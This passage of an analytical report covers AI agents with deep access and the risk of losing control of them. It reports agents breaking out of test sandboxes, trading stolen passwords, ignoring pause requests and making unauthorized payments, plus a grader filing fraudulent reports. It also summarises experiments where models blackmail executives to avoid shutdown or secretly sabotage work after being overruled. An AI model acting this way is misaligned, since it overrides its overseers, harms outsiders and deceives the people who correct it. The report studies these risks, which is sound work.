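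Companies often give agents deeper access, including permission to change and run company code. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses an unreleased model heavily to write software and automate engineering. Google, Meta and OpenAI also use agents internally. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, assessed the risk that such agents would go rogue.

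Industrial use of general-purpose models is at an earlier stage. In November, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but this was a proof of concept. Armed forces disclose much less. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* reports that Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the US government refused any restrictions. Outsiders can't tell from that dispute what permissions military systems have.

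The adoption figures mostly measure how widely agents have spread, not how many key nodes they can reach. An agent with access to millions of inboxes could learn who relies on whom and send convincing forgeries, but it could not switch off a power station. An agent that maintained one electricity company's software might be able to do so.

Permissions are also only part of an agent's access. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes permissions, what an agent is authorized to do, from affordances, what its surroundings make possible. For example, an office cleaner may have permission to enter one room but carry a key that opens them all. In the incidents of 2026, agents repeatedly used affordances that nobody had meant to give them.

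### Agents that exceeded their permissions

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have reported others. The table gives a selection.

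| Incident | When it happened | What led to it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May to July 2026 | Agents tried to cheat on a very hard hacking test | Access to dozens of outside servers and some private data |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | An agent kept trying to get data for a research task | Access to public and non-public files |
| Hospital statistics | June 2026 | A "highly persistent" agent ignored a government website's refusal | Download of 24 years of data on hospital beds |
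| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June 2026 | An agent wanted to complete a test task | A payment with someone else's money |
| Automated grader | 6 October 2026 | Not explained in press coverage | An attempt to upload fraudulent reports |
| Four Claude cases | One in January 2026, the others reported in July | A test environment was connected to the internet by mistake | Unauthorized access to outside systems |
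| UK government test | Reported in August 2026 | A hacking test had internet access on purpose | Actions affecting real people in 9 of 43 runs |

The Hugging Face incident is the most informative case about inside access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's agents were supposed to work alone and, in many cases, without the internet. From May, they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. In July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for test answers. By 19 July, they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

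These agents divided the work and traded expertise, even though each had its own task. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords for what they called the "swarm". OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from training in which agents were allowed to work together. So many copies may be able to act together without sharing a hidden goal.

The cooperation was clumsy, though. Agents got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, and accepted goals from each other too easily. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system until another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

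On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out an internal OpenAI service they were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt it by 8 July, and the rebuild happened to erase the agents' messages. The agents were back online with a new message board the same day. This reversed the usual roles in the repair formula, since people disabled the agents' network and the agents repaired it within hours.

OpenAI's security alert came 11 days later. Staff then began stopping the test runs and later quarantined the model. The agents had broken into many systems, but they still ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. A model that had copied itself elsewhere would have been much harder to stop.

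People were slow to notice these incidents and to tell each other about them. One OpenAI team had seen signs of the messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand their significance. The Medicare case took longer still. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the breach happened in June and that OpenAI learned of it in August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a general government mailbox. The warning reached Australia's cyber security center on 15 September, and the prime minister announced the breach on 24 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays and worries inside the government.

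There was no sign that the agent had seen anyone's personal information. But a malicious attacker would have had at least eleven weeks to act before the country's cyber security center heard about it.

Several models' written reasoning addressed whether an action was allowed, and the models then went ahead anyway. In the wallet case, the model reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the company's own incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An agent with both faults could do damage even without a wish to take power, if people gave it a badly chosen task and broad access.

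We can't tell from these cases how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Most of the known cases come from tests or research, often with safeguards deliberately turned off. In the four Claude cases, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. The rate of misbehavior also depends heavily on opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records that found no other case as severe as those four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a Claude model overstepped its limits in about a fifth of runs in the British test. Most of the 481 million records showed no sign of internet access, while the British test combined a hacking task with a live connection, a combination that is rarer but more relevant to a takeover.

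Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to contain. The mildest, "deviation", causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The next causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and the last ends in human extinction. All the incidents in the table look like deviations, though the Hugging Face case took considerable effort to contain.

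### Models tested as insiders

Before these incidents, the best-known evidence about AI insiders came from *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic put models in charge of email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

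The researchers tested 16 models, and models from every developer sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals (main finding, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in his write-up of the study).

Real offices rarely offer such neat choices. The researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that models in real use might find another way (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Models may also have detected that the story was artificial. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that belief caused the difference, but it is evidence against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious test.

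The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward never blackmailed anyone in this test, after Anthropic trained them on explanations of its principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well under pressure. This is progress, but a model can improve on one kind of test and still fail others.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for those other failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, a model helps to run experiments at an AI company. It objects on welfare grounds to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to describe itself, but the project lead overrules the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. One other model hid an unauthorized action in a single run, and the remaining ten hid nothing in 200 runs. But many models interfered openly,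 including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs.

The researchers adjusted the scenario until it produced interesting failures, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. The sample of 20 runs per model is also small. A model that secretly sabotaged one run in ten would have about a 12% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs.

In another scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. It sent investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but it refused to falsify the board minutes. In another run, it disobeyed the founder and warned the investors. An insider this inconsistent would be as hard for a conspiracy to rely on as for its employer.

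OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk* notes that Anthropic had seen no such behavior in real deployments, but Lynch and colleagues describe one real case that comes close. After a volunteer who maintains widely used software rejected an agent's code contribution, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to try to coerce them into reversing the decision.

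### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has made finding software vulnerabilities much faster, but people have not sped up as much at fixing them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

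The share is steady, but it amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws, and if it was the same in 2025, the number has more than doubled. Still, the share suggests that attackers are not using AI to exploit nearly everything that researchers find. Many flaws are of little use to an attacker, and criminals need only a few useful ones.

Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* cites a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and some repairs may not have reached the ledger.

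The gap exists because fixing a flaw takes more steps than finding it. Someone has to confirm the report, change the code, check that the change breaks nothing else and release the new version. Then every user has to install it, and a hospital may be unwilling to restart its equipment midweek. AI can help write and test the change, but the hospital still has to find a suitable time to restart. Attackers can use the flaw on any system without the fix.

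Defenders also have AI, and some advantages in using it. A software company can search its own code before selling it, while an outside attacker often has to wait until the product is on sale. AI can also read far more records than people can. When Anthropic searched its 481 million records, a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute per record, a person would have needed about 77 working years to review them. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI probably depends on how quickly organizations install fixes, and old equipment that nobody updates will favor attackers for a long time.

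But defensive AI can share the attackers' faults. In the hospital data case, OpenAI was using another model to grade the agent's work, and that model did not consistently flag the misbehavior. Forlini cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's earlier training may have rewarded successful cheating because the automated grader did not notice it. In the October case, the grader itself misbehaved by trying to submit fraudulent reports. If an agent and its monitor come from the same training process, they may fail together.

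### Why machine speed stops at the factory gate

An attack on a society would combine software with slower things such as factories, vehicles, troops and governments. A formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law gives the limit. Suppose a share s of a job consists of thinking and computing, and an AI does that part k times faster. The job then takes this fraction of its original time:

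s / k + (1 − s)

If computing takes up 99% of the time in a break-in, an AI that works 1,000 times faster would make the whole job about 91 times faster. The same AI would cut a year-long factory project to only about 292 days if planning took 20% of the time and construction took the rest, because concrete still has to set, machines have to arrive, and workers have to learn to use them.

Troops have the same problem. A commander with perfect plans still needs fuel, roads and soldiers who obey, and having a machine write the orders doesn't make the soldiers travel faster. Institutions, by contrast, are slow because officials have to read proposals, argue about them and persuade others to accept the result. An AI could draft a law in seconds, but it could not make a parliament trust it that quickly. This slowness hurt Australia's response to the Medicare breach, but it would also hinder an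 AI that needed a government to do something for it.

The formula understates what an AI could gain, for two reasons. First, better planning can shorten the physical part of a job, for example by avoiding mistakes or doing more tasks at once. Second, an attacker can take over machines that already exist. Vermeer and colleagues warn of a "robotics insider threat", in which an adversary or a misaligned AI exploits a weakness common to many robots. They imagine hijacked trucks, trains and drones attacking the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which would disrupt a third of American container shipping. They add that there may be too few trained people to make repairs if robots have taken over that work.

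That scenario could plausibly do a great deal of damage quickly. It is a less plausible way to run a country afterwards, because the attacker would be wrecking the ports it might need for fuel and spare parts. Robots are also still unreliable at long tasks. If each step succeeds 96% of the time, a job with 20 independent steps has a 44% chance of succeeding on the first try. This limit may not last long, because a robot can often try again and its success rate will probably improve.

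### The case that risk is still low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and widespread unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably catch or limit many of the remaining dangers.

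Nikola Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

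The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though they say it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. Their reasoning still matters here because limited capability offers less protection as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which had much more access to Anthropic's data, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but said that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

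No recorded incident shows AI agents working together to disable a society, or even a government department, and none resembles consolidation. The Hugging Face agents met the first two conditions for paralysis because they could find useful systems and reach them, but they did not try to disable enough of those systems to stop anyone from responding. The outage they caused at OpenAI was a side effect that inconvenienced them too.

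The agents may not have wanted to do these things, or may not have been able to, and we can't tell which from the incidents. The June cases took months to become public, so even if no incidents since September had been reported by December 2026, that would be weak evidence about what agents had done in that period.

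## How delegation to AI could create a center of gravity

The agents behind the incidents of 2026 worked alongside people who could notice what they had done, stop them and repair the damage. That protection weakens as organizations hand more of their work to AI. Enough delegation could give humanity the center of gravity it now lacks.

### From millions of people to a few models

Power is spread out today because anyone who wants to use it needs other people's help. A president who orders a crackdown needs police officers to make the arrests, clerks to process them and technicians to keep the phones working. Delegation replaces some of these people with AI systems. These systems are likely to be much less varied than the people they replace, because running another copy of a good model costs far less than training a new model for each job. Only a few companies make the best models, so tax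 offices, banks and power companies that have little else in common may rely on the same one.

Echevarria's test for a center of gravity was whether a telling blow against one part of the enemy would have the same effect on the rest. By that test, humanity mostly lacks one today. If every official in Lima stopped work, officials in Ottawa would carry on. But if copies of one AI model did the work in both cities, a single fault could stop work in both. A society might therefore create a center of gravity unintentionally, through thousands of purchases that each looked sensible to the buyer.

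A model that many government offices rely on could do harm by stopping, because those offices would stop too. It could also keep working while pursuing a different goal, which would be closer to steering the government than to disabling it. Outages are evidence about the first case but provide very little evidence about the second.

The argument also depends on how deep the delegation goes. An office that uses AI to draft letters has not lost much if its staff can still write them. It becomes dependent on AI when the people who knew how to do the work have left, or when there is too much work for the remaining staff to do themselves.

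### Why needing staff limits power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence limits what they can do. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and employees expose companies that break the law. In one of the report's examples, from 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon. A third official fired the prosecutor, but the refusals showed the country that something was wrong, and Nixon resigned within a year.

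Advanced AI could remove this limit by letting leaders replace people with systems that obey only the leaders. Davidson and colleagues add that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working, since the new rulers could give the strikers' jobs to AI.

They focus mainly on human leaders, but a misaligned AI would face the same limit. As long as it needs human labor, it has to pay, persuade or deceive many people, and any of them may report it. If AI systems already do the work, the misaligned AI needs fewer people. Delegation would therefore help most with consolidation, where inside access and speed hardly help.

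As an illustration with numbers invented for this report, suppose a scheme needs 100 officials, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If copies of one model do all 100 jobs and respond alike, there may be only one decision about whether to refuse.

| Who does the 100 jobs | Separate decisions | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|
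| 100 officials | 100 | 13% |
| 50 officials and 50 copies of one model | 51 | 36% |
| 20 officials and 80 copies of one model | 21 | 65% |
| Copies of five unrelated models | 5 | 90% |
| 100 copies of one model | 1 | 98% |

Buying from five suppliers hardly helps, because each model refuses so rarely. Raising each model's chance of refusing helps much more. If each of the five had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that none of them refused would fall to 3%. A single model would need an 87% chance of refusing to protect people as well as the 100 officials do.

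That may be achievable. A developer can train a model to refuse unlawful orders and test it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a hundred officials. If the training worked, the model would refuse in every office at once. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure on developers to build such models, especially for governments and armed forces. But they point out that laws and instructions often conflict, and that an AI system may know too little about recent events to recognize an illegal order. The problem is worse with a misaligned AI, because its training would already have failed.

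The illustration probably exaggerates the contrast. Officials fear the same boss and watch their colleagues, so their choices are not independent, and real schemes may meet no refusal more often than 13% of the time. Copies of a model don't always respond alike either. In Lynch and colleagues' tests, the same model often interfered in some runs of a scenario and not in others. Copies with different instructions, each seeing a different part of the scheme, would probably vary more.

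### How concentrated AI already is

Market concentration varies widely by measure, but it looks high by revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI earned 89% of AI startups' revenue in May 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, though that excludes established companies such as Google. In August, 43.8% of the American businesses tracked by Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software, paid Anthropic for subscriptions or usage (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*).

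The market looks broad when measured by usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In the last full week of June, Anthropic had 17.6% of OpenRouter's traffic and OpenAI 4.5%, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on the service's data. Lawfare puts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about 61% of usage among the top models on the service. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models and compare prices, so it probably overstates variety. Measuring by revenue makes the market look more concentrated than it is, because cheap models earn little per task.

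Neither measure shows how many organizations could manage if their main model disappeared. The closest figure is in *Anthropic's breakout month*, where Kharazian found that 16% of businesses in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. Kharazian suggests that different teams may prefer different tools, or that companies may be trying a second supplier before they settle on one. Neither is quite the same as having a backup. If a company's engineers use one model and its sales staff use another, the failure of either model stops one team's work unless that team can switch.

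Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink because training costs keep rising, the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. They also list reasons to expect the opposite, including how cheaply followers can now copy the leaders, but find them weaker. The growth of Chinese models since then fits these opposing reasons, at least for models slightly behind the best.

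The models themselves also depend on shared suppliers. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Anthropic offers its models through all three, and Amazon is also one of its main investors. OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft and Amazon. A hospital that pays for two rival models as a precaution could find that both run on the same cloud.

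### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from rival companies can also fail together because they make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

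Shared mistakes matter whenever one model checks another. Suppose each of two models misses one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss one harmful action in a hundred. If the second model misses half of what the first one misses, both miss one in twenty, which is five times as many. Adding a third model from a third company would also help less if it tended to make the same mistakes.

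Similar mistakes on test questions make it more likely that a trick that works on one model will work on others, though they don't show that the models share goals or would help each other. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that users can get around every safeguard in the industry in at least some narrow circumstances. The details of these safeguards differ between companies, so a single trick might not work on all of them, but an attacker who has beaten one kind will have a good idea where to begin with the next.

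### When a shared supplier fails

When a software failure hits organizations that many others depend on, the share of machines that fail is a poor guide to the damage. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals, so airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations around the world.

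CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Repairs took much longer because computers that could not start could not download the correction, and technicians often had to go to each one. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the affected systems were working again by 25 July. The disruption lasted longer where one repair had to wait for another. Most American airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its software for assigning crews could not catch up with all the changes.

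Three large cloud failures followed in the autumn of 2025.

| Supplier and date | What went wrong | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | Automated programs interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database | About 15 hours |
| Microsoft Azure, 29 October 2025 | A faulty change to settings spread through the network | About 8 hours |
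| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | An automatically generated file grew too large for the software that read it | About 3 hours for most traffic, 6 in total |

Each of these suppliers had many data centers and backup machines, but the backups did not help because the fault was in something the machines shared. All three failures disrupted well-known websites and apps in many countries. None came close to paralyzing a government, and people who lost a service for an afternoon mostly waited.

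AI services fail too. The Next Web (2026) reported a Claude outage on 23 June 2026 and several other recent incidents in which Claude models returned more errors than usual.

These cases support the claim that one supplier can interrupt the work of thousands of organizations at once. They are weaker evidence about how long an attacker could keep those organizations from working, because the suppliers wanted to fix the fault, customers trusted their instructions, and nothing was working against the repairs. In the repair formula, the failure rate dropped to zero as soon as engineers found the cause.

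### Anthropic's best models withdrawn in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government abruptly removed two leading AI models from the market, which comes close to a natural experiment on dependence. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while a small number of trusted partners used Mythos for defensive security work.

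On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable and Mythos for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that the shutdown took only hours and that the order was the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. The government believed that someone had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos after 26 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

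#### Who lost service and what stopped

Everyone who used Fable lost it, but all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. People complained most about the losses in computer security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier that month. Many companies with access were using it to look for software flaws and test their defenses, and they had to stop. More than a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders.

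None of the accounts describes a hospital, bank or power company that could no longer operate.

#### Who switched

On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of traffic rose from 19.1% the week before Fable launched to 20.7% in the week of the launch, then fell to 17.6% two weeks later. About half of that fall only reversed the gain from the launch. Anthropic's total traffic fell by about 5%, which suggests that many Fable users went back to an older Claude model.

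Meanwhile GLM, a family of Chinese models, went from almost nothing to 6.7%. The price and quality of a new GLM version probably explain most of this rise, though the withdrawal may have made people more willing to try it. Daily figures in *Quantitative Analysis* show that GLM's traffic was below its usual level in the three days after the withdrawal. It jumped on 16 June, when GLM's developer announced the new version at a tenth of Fable's price. *Quantitative Analysis* presents the rise as GLM taking Anthropic's share, but GLM gained more than Anthropic lost, so it must have taken users from other companies too.

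*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June and has since recovered. Wright (2026), in *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*, reports from Ramp's data on 70,000 businesses that Fable still brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers by August. Many businesses found the model too expensive.

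#### What the withdrawal can tell us

Fable was withdrawn within days of its release, while older models were still available. Customers adapted because few had come to rely on it. The research firm Forrester likewise noted that they had not had time to build it into their work. The episode is good evidence that dependence on Fable was shallow, but it doesn't show that people could cope just as easily with losing a model that had done their payroll for five years.

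It does show how far a single decision can reach. After one letter to one company, users worldwide lost access to a product on a Friday evening. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya warned that the most capable AI comes from a few American companies under American law, so Washington can cut off every foreign customer by itself. Those customers can't easily prepare for this, because the government still hasn't published the rules. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* that it isn't even clear which models the rules cover.

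The speed of the withdrawal is partly reassuring. If a widely used model turned out to be misaligned, people would want to switch it off within hours, which is easier when one company runs all the copies. Concentration can therefore create a center of gravity for a misaligned AI as well as for its victims. But the government acted against a model that few people needed, so a false alarm would have done little harm. A false alarm will do more harm if hospitals and power companies come to depend on such models.

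### Whether competition and backups would be enough

Several kinds of protection might keep delegation from creating a center of gravity. They work well against an ordinary failure at one company, but some work much less well if the models share a flaw or cooperate.

**Competing providers** are the most obvious protection, and they worked in June. Anthropic's tests showed that several models from other companies could do the task that had alarmed the government. But models that can easily replace each other may also be similar enough to fail together, so competition protects less against a shared flaw. If models from different companies cooperated, buying three of them would protect an organization no more than buying one. There is little evidence that they would cooperate. The OpenAI agents that worked together in the Hugging Face incident all came from one company, and rival models with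 different goals might have reason to report each other.

**Manual fallback** means going back to people and paper. During the CrowdStrike failure, some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand. Manual fallback protects against both a shared flaw and cooperation between models, provided people can do the work without the suspect systems. Its main weakness is capacity. A hospital on paper treats fewer patients, and no team of clerks could check millions of card payments a day for fraud. It also gets worse with disuse, since people forget skills they never practice and new employees may never learn them.

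Fast recovery depends on who does the repairs. If all models had the same flaw, engineers could still fix it, but everyone would need help in the same week. If the models worked together to obstruct repairs, past recovery times would be a nearly useless guide. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so engineers trying to repair one system might be using another that was working against them. Repairs would then slow down as the damage spread, as in the version of the repair formula in which every system ends up down.

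**AI-assisted defense** has the widest range of outcomes. The executives who protested in June had a strong argument that good models help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. AI helps a great deal if the defender's model lacks the attacking model's flaw, but a model that shares the flaw may give false reassurance. If the two models cooperate, the defender has given an insider access to its alarms. Older models and ordinary software with fixed rules could serve as extra checks. They are less capable, which also makes them less able to conspire.

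### Keeping the ability to work without AI

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, argues that countries should prepare for AI failures because some are unavoidable. Jackson takes this idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, whatever safety devices they have. AI agents add unpredictable behavior to such systems and act so fast that people have little time to respond. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of agents but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

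Safety researchers usually present such preparation as a worthwhile sacrifice, but Jackson presents it as a way to win. Getting advanced AI first only starts the benefits, and accidents reduce them. A country that adopts AI later but handles failures better could therefore overtake one that started sooner. Jackson wants individuals, companies and local governments to prepare as well as national ones, and uses civil defense and the terrorism preparations that followed the September 2001 attacks as models.

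This is probably the most persuasive way to make the argument to a government worried about falling behind. Whether it is true depends on how often AI fails and how much damage each failure does, and nobody has good figures for either. Jackson also focuses on accidents short of catastrophe. The same backups would help against a deliberate attack, but an attacker can wait until they are weakest, whereas accidents happen at random.

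Organizations may still not pay to keep staff who can take over when AI fails. In an invented example, a benefits office saves $1 million a year by using AI, and would have to give up $200,000 of that to keep enough trained staff. A month-long failure would cost it $3 million without those staff and $1 million with them, so they are worth their cost only if the chance of such a failure is more than 10% a year. The outages of 2024 and 2025 lasted hours or days, so a manager going by that record will probably let the staff go. This calculation doesn't include the harm if hundreds of offices fail in the same month and none can help the others. No single manager has a reason to pay to prepare for that, so keeping enough capacity for a general failure probably requires public money or a legal duty.

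Using several suppliers is cheaper but less effective. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, because reliance on one project creates a single point of failure. After the June withdrawal, *Quantitative Analysis* recommended that companies keep a second model ready to take over. Both proposals require extra contracts and testing, and staff who understand more than one system. Each new supplier also gives an attacker another possible way in, so an office that adds a second model without limiting what either can do may end up less safe.

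Keeping a full human replacement for everything AI does would be too expensive. A sensible backup plan would start with the few functions that other repairs depend on, such as restarting electricity and paying repair crews, and with the ability to contact other institutions and switch AI systems off. The people responsible would need to practice with the AI disconnected, because an untested plan may depend on something stored in the failed system, such as a password.

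## How officials responded to a simulated AI attack

Backups and manual procedures only help if someone decides in time to use them. In 2025, the research organization RAND ran an exercise in which players had to make such decisions during a worldwide cyberattack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. The players' main problem was that the right response depended on who was attacking, and they did not know.

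### Two hours in a simulated crisis

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator played the national security advisor. Each run lasted two hours, and players did not have to prepare.

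In the first turn, a cyberattack hits robots, drones, self-driving vehicles and the control systems of water and power companies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

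Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied between runs. The fourth group was all officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts. Smith and colleagues do not separate the officials' views from the analysts', so the results are better evidence of what well-informed people worry about than of how a real cabinet would behave.

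### One attack, three incompatible responses

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favored | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to stop Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member of the coalition |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

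Players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely on securing the world's networks.

The players kept proposing measures, and uncertainty about further attacks made them favor more aggressive responses, including ones that would themselves cause disruption. But they could not safely choose a response aimed at one particular attacker.

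An example with invented numbers shows how sure officials would have had to be. Suppose a response has a value of 10 if it targets the right attacker and -30 if it targets the wrong one, because it might start a war. It is then worth choosing only if the government is more than 75% sure who the attacker is. If the government thinks there is a 50% chance that China did it, a 30% chance that terrorists did and a 20% chance that an AI did, no targeted response is worth choosing.

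An AI could therefore gain time just by keeping officials less than 75% confident that any one suspect was responsible, without framing anyone convincingly. If it convincingly framed China, the result could be worse than hesitation, because the United States might act decisively against the country whose help it needed most.

Better evidence of who was attacking would not have removed every obstacle to a response. Ukraine's leaders knew who was seizing Crimea in 2014 and still held back. In the second turn, the players knew AI agents were responsible, but they did not know what the agents wanted, how to communicate with them or how to fight them. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Many players thought the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. But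 RAND had written that spread into the scenario, so we can't infer from it how much a week's delay would matter in a real attack.

### Measures that fit any attacker

Players also suggested measures that would be worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the computer defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have broken into, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These suggestions are probably the most useful result of the exercise, because a government could start on all of them while investigators were still trying to identify the attacker.

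Smith and colleagues call these responses "no-regret," meaning that they make sense against any attacker. The government could still regret isolating a data center that turned out to be clean, and China might mistake a sudden effort to protect American military communications for preparation for war.

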